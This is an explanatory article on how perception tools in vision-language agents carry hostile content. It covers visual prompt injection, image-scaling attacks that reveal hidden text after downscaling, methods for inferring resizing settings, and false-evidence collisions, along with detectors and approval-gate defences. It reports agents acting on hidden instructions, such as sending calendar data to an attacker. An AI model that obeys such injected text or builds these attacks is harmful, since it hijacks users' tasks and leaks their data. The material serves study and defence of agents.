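# Adversarial content returned by perception tools in agentic vision pipelines

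## How perception tools bring outside material into a model's context

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal step by step. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next one. Some agents work with images. A computer-use agent operates a computer by viewing its screen and sending clicks and keystrokes, while other agents read scanned documents or steer a robot using its camera. These agents run on vision-language models, which take images and text together and produce text or actions. They get visual information by calling functions known as perception tools, which can take a screenshot, enlarge part of a picture, recognise text, detect objects or fetch a camera frame. The tool output then enters the model's context, which is all the text and images the model uses to produce its next output.

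Most of what these tools pick up comes from people who have nothing to do with the agent or its user. A hostile author can use a web page, an invoice, an advert or a poster on a wall to put material into the model's context.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current developer guide for its Claude models, describes the cycle in detail. A developer's application sends Claude the user's request and a list of tools. Claude answers with one or more tool calls, such as taking a screenshot or left-clicking a given pixel. Each call names a tool and its inputs. Claude has no direct connection to the computer, so the application runs the calls in order and sends back a result for each. Claude then asks for more actions or, once it judges the task finished, replies in plain text. Anthropic calls this repeated exchange the agent loop.

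OpenAI's guide describes the same exchange, in which an application sends the model a task, executes the actions the model requests, and returns a screenshot. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends that the model write short scripts to drive the interface, but the model still receives the screenshots. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-step loop for Android agents that run on a separate computer. In this loop, the agent's software draws numbered boxes over the buttons before it passes the screenshot to the model.

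The survey by Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, gives the loop a compact form. At step $t$ the agent collects an observation $o_t$, retrieves whatever it has stored that seems relevant, $m_t$, and draws a proposed action from the model:

$$\tilde{a}_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The security problem is that the action depends on $o_t$, so whoever wrote part of $o_t$ has some influence over the action. That influence also lasts beyond the current step. In Anthropic's sample code, the application appends every result to a list of messages and resends the whole list on each turn, so a sentence in the third screenshot is still in the context at the tenth step unless the developer removes it.

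### What the tools return

A perception tool may return an image, text, an object's name or a position on the screen. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assembles a typical set of these tools for a small vision-language model, with text recognition, detection, segmentation, depth estimation, counting and simple image edits such as cropping.

| Perception tool | What it returns | Form |
|---|---|---|
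| Screenshot | The whole display, or the visible part of a browser page | Pixels |
| Crop or zoom | One rectangle of the display or of an image, often enlarged | Pixels |
| Camera call | A frame of the physical scene | Pixels |
| Text recognition | The words in an image | Text |
| Object detection | A name for each object and a box around it | Labels and coordinates |
| Segmentation | A mask covering the exact area of an object | Pixels or coordinates |
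| Page reading | The elements of a page, with their names | Text |

Many agents use page reading alongside screenshots. When a browser loads a page, it builds the Document Object Model (DOM), a tree whose nodes are the page's headings, paragraphs, links, images and form fields. From the DOM it derives an accessibility tree, the structured list of on-screen elements that a browser or operating system exposes to assistive software such as screen readers. Each entry has a role ("button", "link") and usually a name. The page-reading call in Anthropic's *Browser use tool* returns this tree as text and tags each element with a reference, such as "ref_2", so that the model can click it without first finding it in a picture. Embedded video, remote desktops and interfaces that a page draws directly onto a canvas often have no useful entry in the tree, so the agent falls back on screenshots and coordinates.

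The form of a tool's result affects how an attacker can use it. With a screenshot, the vision-language model reads any text in the image itself. With text recognition, a separate program first converts the image to a string, which looks like any other text in the context. A detector returns a name and a box, which leaves little room for a written command, but either can be wrong. Mao and colleagues write the model's evidence after $t$ tool calls as $E_t = (I, z_1, \ldots, z_t)$, the original image plus every result so far, so a false result from the first call becomes part of the evidence behind every later call.

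### One invoice, many authors

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to check that the total on a paper supplier's invoice page matches the £4,180 on the purchase order, and to approve the invoice if it does. So far, the model's context contains the bookkeeper's request and instructions from the agent's developer and the model's provider, but nothing written by an outsider.

The model requests the supplier's page and then a screenshot. The model writes both calls, but the image that comes back contains material from half a dozen sources. The supplier's web developers wrote the menus and buttons, and someone in its accounts department typed the line items. A delivery driver may have filled in the notes field. An advertising network chose the banner. If a chat notification was on screen when the screenshot was taken, its text came from whoever had just messaged the bookkeeper. Even the browser's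 frame is mixed, since the browser draws the tab but the site supplies the tab's title.

The total on the invoice page is in small print, so the model calls the zoom tool with the corners of a rectangle and gets that part of the page back at full resolution. The supplier, or anyone else able to alter that part of the page, controls what the returned image shows. The full invoice is attached as a scan, which the model sends to a text recognition tool. Whoever prepared the scan could have written the text that comes back, and the recogniser may have added mistakes. The model then reads the accessibility tree to find the Approve button. The site's developers wrote most of the names in the tree, but an image's description may come from the person who uploaded it.

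The model then compares the figures and either clicks or does not. The bookkeeper contributed one sentence to the context, and almost all the material that determines whether the model clicks came from other people.

### Data, instructions and pixels

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first account of what an attacker can do with this. In the attack they called indirect prompt injection, instructions that someone other than the user has hidden in material the agent reads change what the agent does. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues instead put instructions on web pages, invisible to a human reader, and found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, then running on GPT-4, followed them when it read the page. They also described delivery by email and through text that users copy and paste,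 and predicted that models able to accept images would accept prompts hidden in them. Indirect prompt injection delivered through images is called visual prompt injection.

Older systems had the same weakness, but engineers were able to fix it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes telephone networks that carried control signals on the same line as the voice, which let callers whistle commands to the switch until engineers moved the signals to a separate channel. Databases have a similar fix, a form of query that never executes user input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent, because they have no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token (a word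 or piece of a word) from the sequence so far. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can persuade to use its authority on their behalf, and limit what it can do.

Applications label tool output as tool output, and providers train models to give it less authority than the user. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how strongly such labels affect the way a model represents text internally. They wrapped identical web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the text never varied, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then ran it on a real conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that the style of the text outweighed its label. Passages of the model's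 own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text.

Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose with measured confusion, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest. A separate test covered six OpenAI models from 2025, with an attacker who could write on a web page but had no access to the model. Ordinary injected commands mostly failed, succeeding 0–2% of the time on five models and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised success to between 56% and 70%. In an ablation, rewording the forged reasoning to remove that style while keeping the argument intact cut success from 61% to 10%, which is better evidence of cause than the correlation alone. These tests all used text, so applying the percentages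 to words inside an image would be a guess.

Trusted and untrusted content is harder to separate in a screenshot than in text. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a proposed defence for computer-use agents, divides each observation into a trusted part, supplied by the application itself, and an untrusted part from third parties. In a browser it can do this for each DOM node, and it assumes that the software running the agent already knows which parts are trusted. A screenshot has only pixels, with no record of where the supplier's button, the driver's note or the advert came from. The application returns it as a single image under a single label, although *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such observations as "mixed-trust by default". The same limit affects investigations after an attack. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) defines the entry point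 of a compromise as the call that returned the malicious data, down to the line of code. For an agent that works by screenshots, that will usually be the screenshot call, wherever the malicious content appeared in the image.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a screenshot can also contain things that a person looking at the same phone does not see, so the user cannot be relied on to notice them. Developers who want a record of authorship have to keep it outside the model, as a provenance label. The alternative is to keep untrusted images away from the privileged model that plans and acts, and have a quarantined model that cannot act read them instead.

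### Injected instructions and false evidence

In the invoice example, someone with access to the notes field writes a line telling AI assistants to change the supplier's bank details before approving anything. This line is an injected instruction. If the agent obeys it, the agent drops the bookkeeper's task, at least for a moment, and takes up the attacker's.

False evidence is tool output that contains no instruction but misdescribes the scene, so that the agent errs while still pursuing the user's task. For example, a page may show £4,180 where the agent looks, while the Approve button commits the company to £4,810. The agent reads the lower figure, finds that it matches the expected amount, and approves the invoice.

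Whether a page contains a command or a false fact determines which defences can help. OpenAI tells developers that text on a page cannot grant permission or override the user. Anthropic runs classifiers over tool output and, when they flag a likely injection, steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the user. Both measures target commands, so they do not address a wrong invoice total. Even a model that separated data from instructions perfectly would accept the £4,180, because the bookkeeper asked it to treat the page as data about the invoice. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that the layer that runs tools can take their outputs as fact about the environment, though the environment is the least trusted part of the system.

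A screenshot that was accurate when an agent took it can be wrong by the time the agent's click arrives. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), the attacker uses this delay to try to make the click land on a different element from the one the agent meant to press. Some attacks combine false information with a request. *MobileProbe* (2026), a security test for phone agents, includes fake dialog boxes inside an app that misstate what is happening on the phone and prompt the agent to tap.

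### Attackers' positions and knowledge

Most commonly, the attacker writes content on a page, which is also the weakest position to attack from. In *WebTrap* (2026), the attacker can fill in only the parts of a site that are open to any user, and only before the task begins. The attacker knows roughly what kind of job the agent does there, but not the specific task, the model or any defence. An attacker may instead supply a file, as in David C's example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV that software will score. If the agent sees through a robot's or phone's camera, the attacker can place an object in the room, such as a printed sign.

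Attackers who run software on the same machine can do more. The attacker in the mistimed-click study needs only ordinary user-level privileges, which a malicious app or browser extension would provide, and Zhang and colleagues found ways for a hostile Android app to alter a screenshot before the agent read it. The last position is inside the tools themselves. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) assumes a compromised third-party script, such as one from an advertising kit, that changes the list of tools the agent can see on a page, even if the page is otherwise legitimate.

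An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from the attacker's position. A white-box attack uses access to the model's internals, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs. *WebTrap* assumes even less access, since its attacker cannot query the agent at all. The attacker in *AgentHijack* (2026) controls one image region on a web page but can optimise that image against the target model itself. Success under those conditions shows that a weakness exists, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker without such access could exploit a closed commercial model. However, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most attacks on agents succeed black-box, though the literature covers text and code far better than images.

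In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence. *Secure-CUA* allows for an attacker who may know the defence and adjust to it. Static tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Ye and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which human testers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

### Measures

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal, but studies define success quite differently. In *WebTrap*, the user checks only whether the task was done, so a hijacking must also leave the user's task complete to go unnoticed. *AgentHijack* reports a separate figure for each of several stages between the screenshot and the executed action.

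Attempt rate is the share of trials in which the agent starts on the attacker's goal, whether or not it finishes. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a test of visual prompt injection in web pages and messages, reports both attempt and completion rates. On its Amazon tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, attempted the attacker's goal in 47.8% of trials and completed it in 31.7%. The older Sonnet 3.5 attempted it in 5.6% and completed it in 4.4%. When an agent starts but doesn't finish, it may have decided against the goal partway through, or it may have lacked the skill to complete it, a protection that disappears as models improve.

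Neither rate means much without utility on clean tasks, the share of ordinary jobs the agent finishes when nobody is attacking. An agent that refuses to open web pages has an attack success rate of zero, but it can't finish tasks that require them. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes building the separation of instructions and data into a model, reports general usefulness alongside a test of that separation. The test puts an unrelated instruction in either the part of the input meant for commands or the part meant for data, and rewards the model for following it only in the command part. Clean runs matter even more when an attack supplies false evidence, because agents sometimes misread genuine invoices too. The effect of the attack is the increase in wrong totals over that baseline.

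## Attacks on image resizing

Software often shrinks the image that a perception tool returns before the model receives it. An attacker who knows how that software works can make an image that shows one thing at full size and something else after shrinking.

### How software shrinks an image

Older image classifiers needed a fixed input size. VGG19, a 2014 network long used as a standard test model, accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels, so larger photographs have to be shrunk to fit. Some vision-language models process an image at or near its original resolution, while others resize every image to a fixed square. Even when a model can take a large image, the application that calls it may shrink the image first to save computation.

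To reduce a row of $n$ pixels to $n'$, a resizing program moves along the row in steps of $\beta = n/n'$ and computes one output pixel at each position. It places a small window, called a kernel, over the position and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside. It then does the same for the columns. The common methods differ in the kernel's width and weights.

| Method | How it computes an output pixel | Source pixels read per output pixel | Share of the image read at a tenfold reduction |
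|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the closest source pixel | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear | Averages nearby pixels, with weights that fall in a straight line with distance | 4 | 4% |
| Bicubic | Averages a wider group, with weights that follow a cubic curve | 16 | 16% |
| Area averaging | Averages every pixel in the block equally | 100 | 100% |

The first three rows assume a kernel of fixed width. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) found fixed kernels in the OpenCV and TensorFlow libraries. Pillow widens its bilinear and bicubic kernels in proportion to the reduction, so its windows overlap and cover the whole image. Two programs that both use "bilinear" resizing can therefore read very different shares of the same image.

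### The attacker's problem

Every output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels, so resizing is a linear map, apart from rounding. For one colour channel of a large image $S$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the small image $D$ is

$$D = L\,S\,R$$

where $L$ combines the rows and $R$ combines the columns. The numbers in $L$ and $R$ depend on the method and the two image sizes, and not on the picture. The attacker picks an innocent large image $S$ and a small target image $T$, then looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that turns one into the other:

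$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|L(S+\Delta)R - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The attacker minimises the total squared change to the large image, which roughly measures how noticeable the change is. Every pixel of the small image must be within $\varepsilon$ of the target, and the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 255. Standard optimisation software can solve this problem. The problem does not depend on the AI model, so one altered image works against any model that uses the same resizing step.

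Take an 8 by 8 grid that a program reduces to 2 by 2, so $\beta = 4$. If nearest-neighbour resizing copies the first pixel of each 4 by 4 block, then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0&1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and $R$ is the same matrix turned on its side. The program reads the first and fifth pixels of the first and fifth rows. Those 4 pixels out of 64 decide the whole result, and the other 60 can show anything. If the grid is white and the attacker wants the top-left output pixel to be black, one changed pixel is enough.

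With area averaging, each row of $L$ contains four entries of ¼ instead of a single 1. The top-left output pixel is the average of 16 source pixels, so it turns black only if all 16 are black. Even a mid-grey output requires the attacker to blacken about half the block or darken all of it by half, which leaves a visible speckled or grey patch in the same place in the large image. The attacker can still choose the small image, but can no longer hide it by changing only a few pixels.

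The size of the reduction matters as much as the method. Quiring and colleagues showed that, for a kernel of width $\sigma$ and a reduction by a factor of $\beta$ in each dimension, the share of source pixels that affect the output is at most $\sigma^2/\beta^2$. An attacker cannot change $\sigma$, but can raise $\beta$ by supplying a bigger image. Bilinear resizing with a fixed-width kernel uses at most a quarter of the pixels in the 8 by 8 grid, but at most 4% of those in an image that it reduces tenfold.

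### Attacks on image classifiers

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced these attacks and used them to make cloud image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent mislabel pictures, without advance information about each service's resizing method or target size. Quiring and colleagues then worked out why the attacks succeed and tested them on 600 photographs with VGG19, shrinking the images by factors of two to ten. The attacks almost always produced the chosen small image with every library and method tested. The lowest success rate was 87%, for Pillow's bilinear resizing.

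Hiding the change from people was harder. Quiring and colleagues showed altered images to 36 participants, who missed the change in most of the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow when the reduction was more than fivefold. The participants always spotted the embedded picture in images made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

Quiring and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks against area averaging. These always produced the chosen label but largely overwrote the original picture. They averaged 8.6 and 6.7 decibels on a standard scale of image similarity, on which the team treated more than 25 as a strong match and less than 15 as a failure to disguise the attack. A second defence replaced each pixel that the resizer would read with the median of its neighbours. It restored the original label for nearly all the altered images. An attacker who knew about this defence left visible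 traces after rewriting only 20% of the pixels in each neighbourhood.

By 2020, the problem looked close to solved for classifiers, where an attack can only produce false evidence in the form of a wrong label. A vision-language model can also read text, so the downscaled image can contain an instruction.

### The Trail of Bits disclosure

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the first well-known use of the technique for prompt injection. Its main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for running Gemini models, connected to Zapier, a service that links an AI agent to other applications. A user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, Google's software shrank it, and an instruction appeared in the version that Gemini received. Gemini then used Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar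 to an attacker's email address.

No one had to approve that step. The researchers had used Zapier's default configuration, which marks the connection as trusted in Gemini CLI's settings file, and Gemini CLI runs calls to trusted connections without asking. According to a summary of press coverage by AllMind AI, a market-news service, Google replied that this was not a vulnerability in the default product because the user must first disable a safeguard. The researchers and Google seem to be referring to different defaults. Gemini CLI may ask for approval when first installed, but someone who copies Zapier's standard configuration turns that off, perhaps without realising it.

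Trail of Bits also demonstrated successful attacks on Vertex AI Studio (Google's platform for developers), Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's agent. The firm gave no success rates.

In all these cases, the model received a different image from the one the user had. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image. Even a careful user would have found nothing wrong with that image, because it contained no readable instruction. A user can find text in a colour close to its background by raising the contrast, but here there were no letters to find until the software combined pixels to resize the image.

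Trail of Bits released a tool called Anamorpher that makes images whose hidden text appears after nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic resizing. For the bicubic method, it starts with a picture that has large dark areas. Within each group of 16 pixels, the tool brightens those that have much more weight than the others, so that the dark area turns red when the software shrinks it. The pixels that will form the letters stay almost unchanged, so the small image shows black text on red.

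The attacker has to know which resizing method the target uses, and libraries implement the same method differently. Trail of Bits identified each system's method by sending test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the distortions. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) recovered the sizes as well, using only ordinary questions. Many vision-language models cut an image into square patches before processing it. Hu and colleagues sent pictures of coloured grids and asked the model to count the cells. When the cell edges lined up exactly with the patch edges, no patch contained a boundary, and the model's accuracy fell sharply.

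If a model resizes every image to $S$ by $S$ pixels and then cuts it into patches of $P$ by $P$, a grid on a canvas of width $L$ causes these collapses each time the cell size reaches a multiple of

$$T = \frac{PL}{S}$$

Suppose the collapses come every 28 pixels on a 1,120-pixel canvas. Then $S/P = 40$, which fits a 560-pixel image with 14-pixel patches or a 640-pixel image with 16-pixel patches. To choose between them, the attacker shrinks some test images to each size in advance and checks which set gets answers closer to those for the originals. The method worked on open Qwen models and on commercial GPT and Claude models. It assumes the system does not crop the image, which an attacker can also check. Keeping its resizing settings secret therefore gives a company little protection.

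Trail of Bits recommended that developers limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. If an application must shrink an image, it should show the user the exact version the model will get. The firm's strongest recommendation was that text inside an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit approval. This approval step works even when nobody has noticed the hidden text. A preview helps only if someone is there to look at it, and someone is seldom watching an agent that takes a screenshot every few seconds.

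The demonstrations mostly concerned images that a user uploads directly. An image on a web page goes through more steps before it reaches a computer-use agent. The browser draws it at the size set by the page layout, the screenshot tool captures the result, and the application may then shrink the whole screenshot. An attack that depends on the values of particular pixels has to work after all these steps, so the attacker needs to know more about the agent's set-up than they would to attack through an upload.

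### Adapting the image to the model's answers

Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, automated the search for an image whose injection succeeds. Their program adds a small perturbation to a large picture, queries the model, and scores the result. The score rises if the injection worked and falls if the picture has changed too visibly or the model seems unsure. The program then adjusts the perturbation and tries again. The attacker needs only black-box access but must be able to query the model repeatedly.

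A December 2025 paper reported an attack success rate of 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, against 32.1% for static attacks, which don't adapt to the model's answers. But its detailed results list 87% for one search method and 91% for another, each over 100 trials drawn from 20 images. Those tables leave out the static attacks, so the size of the advantage is hard to check.

It is also unclear which resizing step the attack defeated. The paper refers to the model's internal preprocessing, but the published algorithm scales the image itself before querying the model. Success varied only between 86% and 92% across three resizing methods, which is surprising given that Trail of Bits needed a different technique for each. Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible based on a distance measure, without testing human viewers. Their average distances convert to roughly 21 and 23 decibels on the scale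 Quiring and colleagues used, a little short of a strong match. *Chameleon* is reasonable evidence that feedback helps an attacker, but its exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Words in the coarse structure of a picture

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, November 2026) describes another attack, which does not rely on unread pixels. An image generator paints a busy scene, such as woven fabric, dense foliage or striped shadows, guided by a black-and-white map of the hidden words. The words form broad areas of light and dark beneath the fine texture. At full size, the texture dominates and a model tends to describe the scene. Shrinking the image removes the texture and leaves the words.

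The team tested 300 images, made from 30 hidden messages and 10 types of scene. They finished the images before querying any of the four closed target models, and used a separate open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to select training examples. Each target model had to describe an image and report any text in it, first at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrunk to 64 by 64. An attack counted as successful only if the model missed the message in the large version and found it in the small one.

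| Target model | Success at 64 by 64 pixels |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% |
| GPT-4o | 60.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33% |
| Average | 58.75% |

An existing generator that embeds patterns in pictures averaged 41.08% on the same test. But the attack depends heavily on extreme shrinking. Average success fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The headline figure comes from shrinking images further than standard classifiers did ten years ago, since VGG19 took images at 224 pixels. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a stress test and do not assume that deployed models shrink images this far. They also do not claim that a person would miss the words, which someone might well see from across a room.

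Area averaging, the defence that worked for classifiers, made little difference in their separate test on 100 images with Qwen2.5-VL. The attack succeeded 68% of the time with no defence and 67% with area averaging. Median filtering, blurring, compression and random masking made no meaningful difference either. Averaging protects against an attacker who controls a few influential pixels, but it preserves a message that is already in the average brightness of each region. This result supports Trail of Bits' earlier warning to developers not to rely on finding the least vulnerable resizing method.

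### Reading hidden text and acting on it

Success in the 300-image test means that a model could read the hidden words when asked to look for text. The model had no opportunity to act. To test what an agent would do, the researchers placed the same images on web pages with both harmless controls and controls belonging to the attacker, then had two agents use the pages.

The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from a baseline of 37.33%. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the figure rose from 12.67% to 30.33%. Harmful actions were much rarer, rising from 2.33% to 4.00% for Gemini and from 1.67% to 3.67% for GPT-4o. Across 300 cases, those increases amount to five or six extra incidents per model, too few to rule out chance.

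Every harmful action by the Gemini agent came in a run where it had also reported the text, so its result splits into two factors:

$$P(\text{act}) = P(\text{perceive}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{perceive}) \approx 0.68 \times 0.06 \approx 0.04$$

Better concealment or sharper vision can raise the first factor to at most 1, which would still leave this agent at about 6%. The second factor depends on whether the model treats the words as an instruction rather than as part of the scene, whether it follows them over the user's task, whether it has a tool that can do what the attacker wants, and whether it has permission to use that tool. The last two conditions were met in the Gemini CLI demonstration, where the agent had an email tool and the settings allowed it to run without the user's approval.

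A low rate of action on a test page is therefore weak evidence about an agent with more powerful tools. Developers also cannot rely on the agent to mention what it has read. Zhao and colleagues inspected the runs and found that GPT-4o more often tried the page's controls without fully stating the hidden instruction, whereas Gemini more often reported the phrase before acting.

### Comparing an image with its smaller versions

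Zhao and colleagues also built ScaleGuard, a detector that checks for the mismatch the attack depends on. A model reads the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. If text that is missing from the large image appears consistently in the small ones, ScaleGuard rejects the input. This test is narrower than a general-purpose injection detector's because it does not depend on the text's meaning.

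ScaleGuard cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 new attack images that were not designed to evade it. It rejected none of the 70 matching clean images. The researchers then gave the attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining on images the detector had missed. On 40 further images, this adaptive attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. The detector's rejection rate for attack images fell from 40.0% to 27.5%.

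One round of adaptation is a weak test, because an attacker could run many more. The effect sizes also depend on who judges success. Under a stricter rule, ScaleGuard reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 17.5% to 7.5%, a difference of four images. The detector raised no false alarms on 70 clean images, but the true rate could still be up to about 4%, which would often interrupt an agent that checked every screenshot. The detector also has to read each image ten times, and the study does not report how long that takes.

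### Different images that become identical

An attacker can also use the same mathematics to make content disappear when the image is resized. In the 8 by 8 example with area averaging, making one pixel brighter by 20 and a neighbour in the same block darker by 20 leaves the block's average unchanged. Since 64 input values produce only 4 outputs, there are at least 60 independent ways to change the large image without affecting the small one. The set of all changes that have no effect on the small image is the null space of the resizing map.

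In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (September 2026) used image resizing to make pairs of pictures that have different correct answers but reach the model as identical data. In one pair, a person counts three marks in the first image and two in the second. After shrinking, the two images are identical bit for bit, so no model can tell them apart. Any model's expected accuracy across the pair is therefore exactly one half, however capable it is and however long it reasons.

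Such pairs do not exist for every resizing set-up. The resizing programs in these models use whole-number weights, and an added pattern must consist of whole numbers no larger than 255, the greatest possible change to a pixel. For a twofold bicubic reduction, the smallest pattern that vanishes is $(1, -3, 3, -1)$ across four neighbouring columns, well within that limit. For a twofold reduction by Lanczos, which has a wider kernel, the pattern would need a value of at least 63,150, and for a bicubic reduction of 1.5 it would need values above five billion.

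Cakiroglu and colleagues checked 20 bicubic configurations. Their method could build pairs for the 17 that shrink the image by a whole-number factor, and they proved that it could not for the three that use fractional factors. They made 45 pairs for three open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B. All 45 matched exactly, while none of 147 control attempts did. Area averaging gives no protection at the whole-number factors they tested, because there it is equivalent to a filter that allows these collisions.

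The researchers designed the pairs to measure models, but an attacker could use the same construction to supply false evidence. For example, a supplier's scanned invoice might contain a mark that the bookkeeper sees but the agent's model never receives. A system that passes images on at their original resolution is immune, and a visible mark needs a suitable background. The researchers tried 200 existing benchmark images, resized to make a twofold reduction possible, and obtained 48 exact pairs, of which only 8 had clearly legible marks.

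Asking the model to look again or reason longer cannot help with such a pair, because the model would only reprocess the same data. The agent has to go back to the original pixels, for example by requesting an enlarged crop of the relevant part.

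## Crop and zoom tools

The model first receives a shrunken overview of the whole page or scene. An enlarged crop restores detail lost in resizing, which can include text that was too small to read in the overview. An attacker can exploit this with ordinary small print, without knowing how the software resizes images.

### How a crop call works

Vision-language models used to process an image once and then answer. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model popularised an approach called thinking with images, in which a model alternates between written reasoning and operations on the image. *Reliable Thinking with Images* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits this process into two stages. The model first gathers visual clues by calling tools, then reasons from them to an answer.

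The zoom on the invoice total was a call of this kind. The corners of the rectangle, which the model sends with the call, define a bounding box. Once the enlarged rectangle is in the context, the model has the question, the overview and the crop, and it either answers or asks for another crop. In slightly simplified form, Li and colleagues write turn $i$ as

$$x_i^{\text{text}} \sim P(\cdot \mid S_i, I, Q), \qquad x_i^{\text{crop}} = f_{\text{tool}}(x_i^{\text{text}}, I)$$

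where $Q$ is the question, $I$ the original image and $S_i$ all the earlier text and crops. Each crop joins the history $S_{i+1}$, so it influences where the model looks next.

Some tools can only zoom, but Anthropic's current computer-use toolset includes zoom as one of 17 actions and enables it by default. Claude gives the corners of a region in screenshot pixels, and the application scales that region to fit the usual screenshot size. Anthropic describes the call as capturing part of the display, which suggests that the application takes a new image instead of cropping the earlier screenshot. If so, an animated page could change between the screenshot and the zoom.

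Other models write their own image-processing code. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026) describes a Google model that writes and runs Python to crop, rotate or draw on an image. The result then goes into the model's context. Google trained the model to zoom in on fine detail without being told to, and reports a 5–10% quality gain on most vision benchmarks. According to Google's *Agentic vision*, the company's robotics models do the same to read instruments and circuit boards. OpenAI sample code gives GPT-6 Astra a function that runs Python on a desktop and can also return images.

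Whether a model uses a fixed crop tool or writes its own Python matters for security. A fixed tool can return only rectangles of the original, so a developer knows what kind of image to expect. A model that writes Python might raise the contrast or turn the picture upside down, and either step could reveal text that is unreadable in any plain crop. The developer can't foresee every operation, so they have to inspect each returned image.

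A few zoom tools also sharpen the crop. The small agent in *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has a zoom tool that takes coordinates from 0 to 1,000 and returns the raw crop, sometimes with a second version that a separate AI model has sharpened. Sharpening models guess at missing detail, and Wei and colleagues warn that they can add details the original pixels do not support. They therefore treat the raw crop as the evidence and do not let a confident answer rest on the sharpened version alone. On a scanned invoice, a sharpener could turn a smudged 1 into a clean 7, creating false evidence even with no attacker involved.

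### Text that appears only in the crop

If the application shrinks a screenshot of a 3,840 × 2,160 display to 1,280 pixels wide, capital letters that were 12 pixels tall become 4 pixels tall. A capital E needs at least five rows of pixels, three for its horizontal strokes and two for the gaps between them, so its strokes blur together at that size.

Now the model zooms in on a rectangle a third as wide as the screen. That region contains 1,280 original pixels across, so it fits the same image size with no shrinking, and the letters are 12 pixels tall again. In general, for a display of width $W$, an image limit of width $w$ and a region covering a fraction $f$ of the display's width, text of height $h$ reaches the model at a height of at least

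$$h' = h \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{w}{fW}\right)$$

provided the region has the same proportions as the screen. A region half the width of this screen would give 8-pixel letters, which may already be legible.

The size of the gap depends on the vendor and the settings. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* lists limits of 1,568 pixels on the long side and 1.15 million pixels in total for the Claude 4.6 models. Current Claude models accept up to 2,576 pixels on the long side. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide advises developers to send screenshots at their original detail, up to 10.24 million pixels, more than this display contains.

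| How the application sends the screenshot | Size of the overview | Height of 12-pixel letters |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to 1,280 pixels wide | 1,280 × 720 | 4 pixels |
| Shrunk to the Claude 4.6 limit | about 1,430 × 804 | about 4.5 pixels |
| Shrunk to the current Claude limit | 2,576 × 1,449 | about 8 pixels |
| At original detail, as OpenAI advises | 3,840 × 2,160 | 12 pixels |

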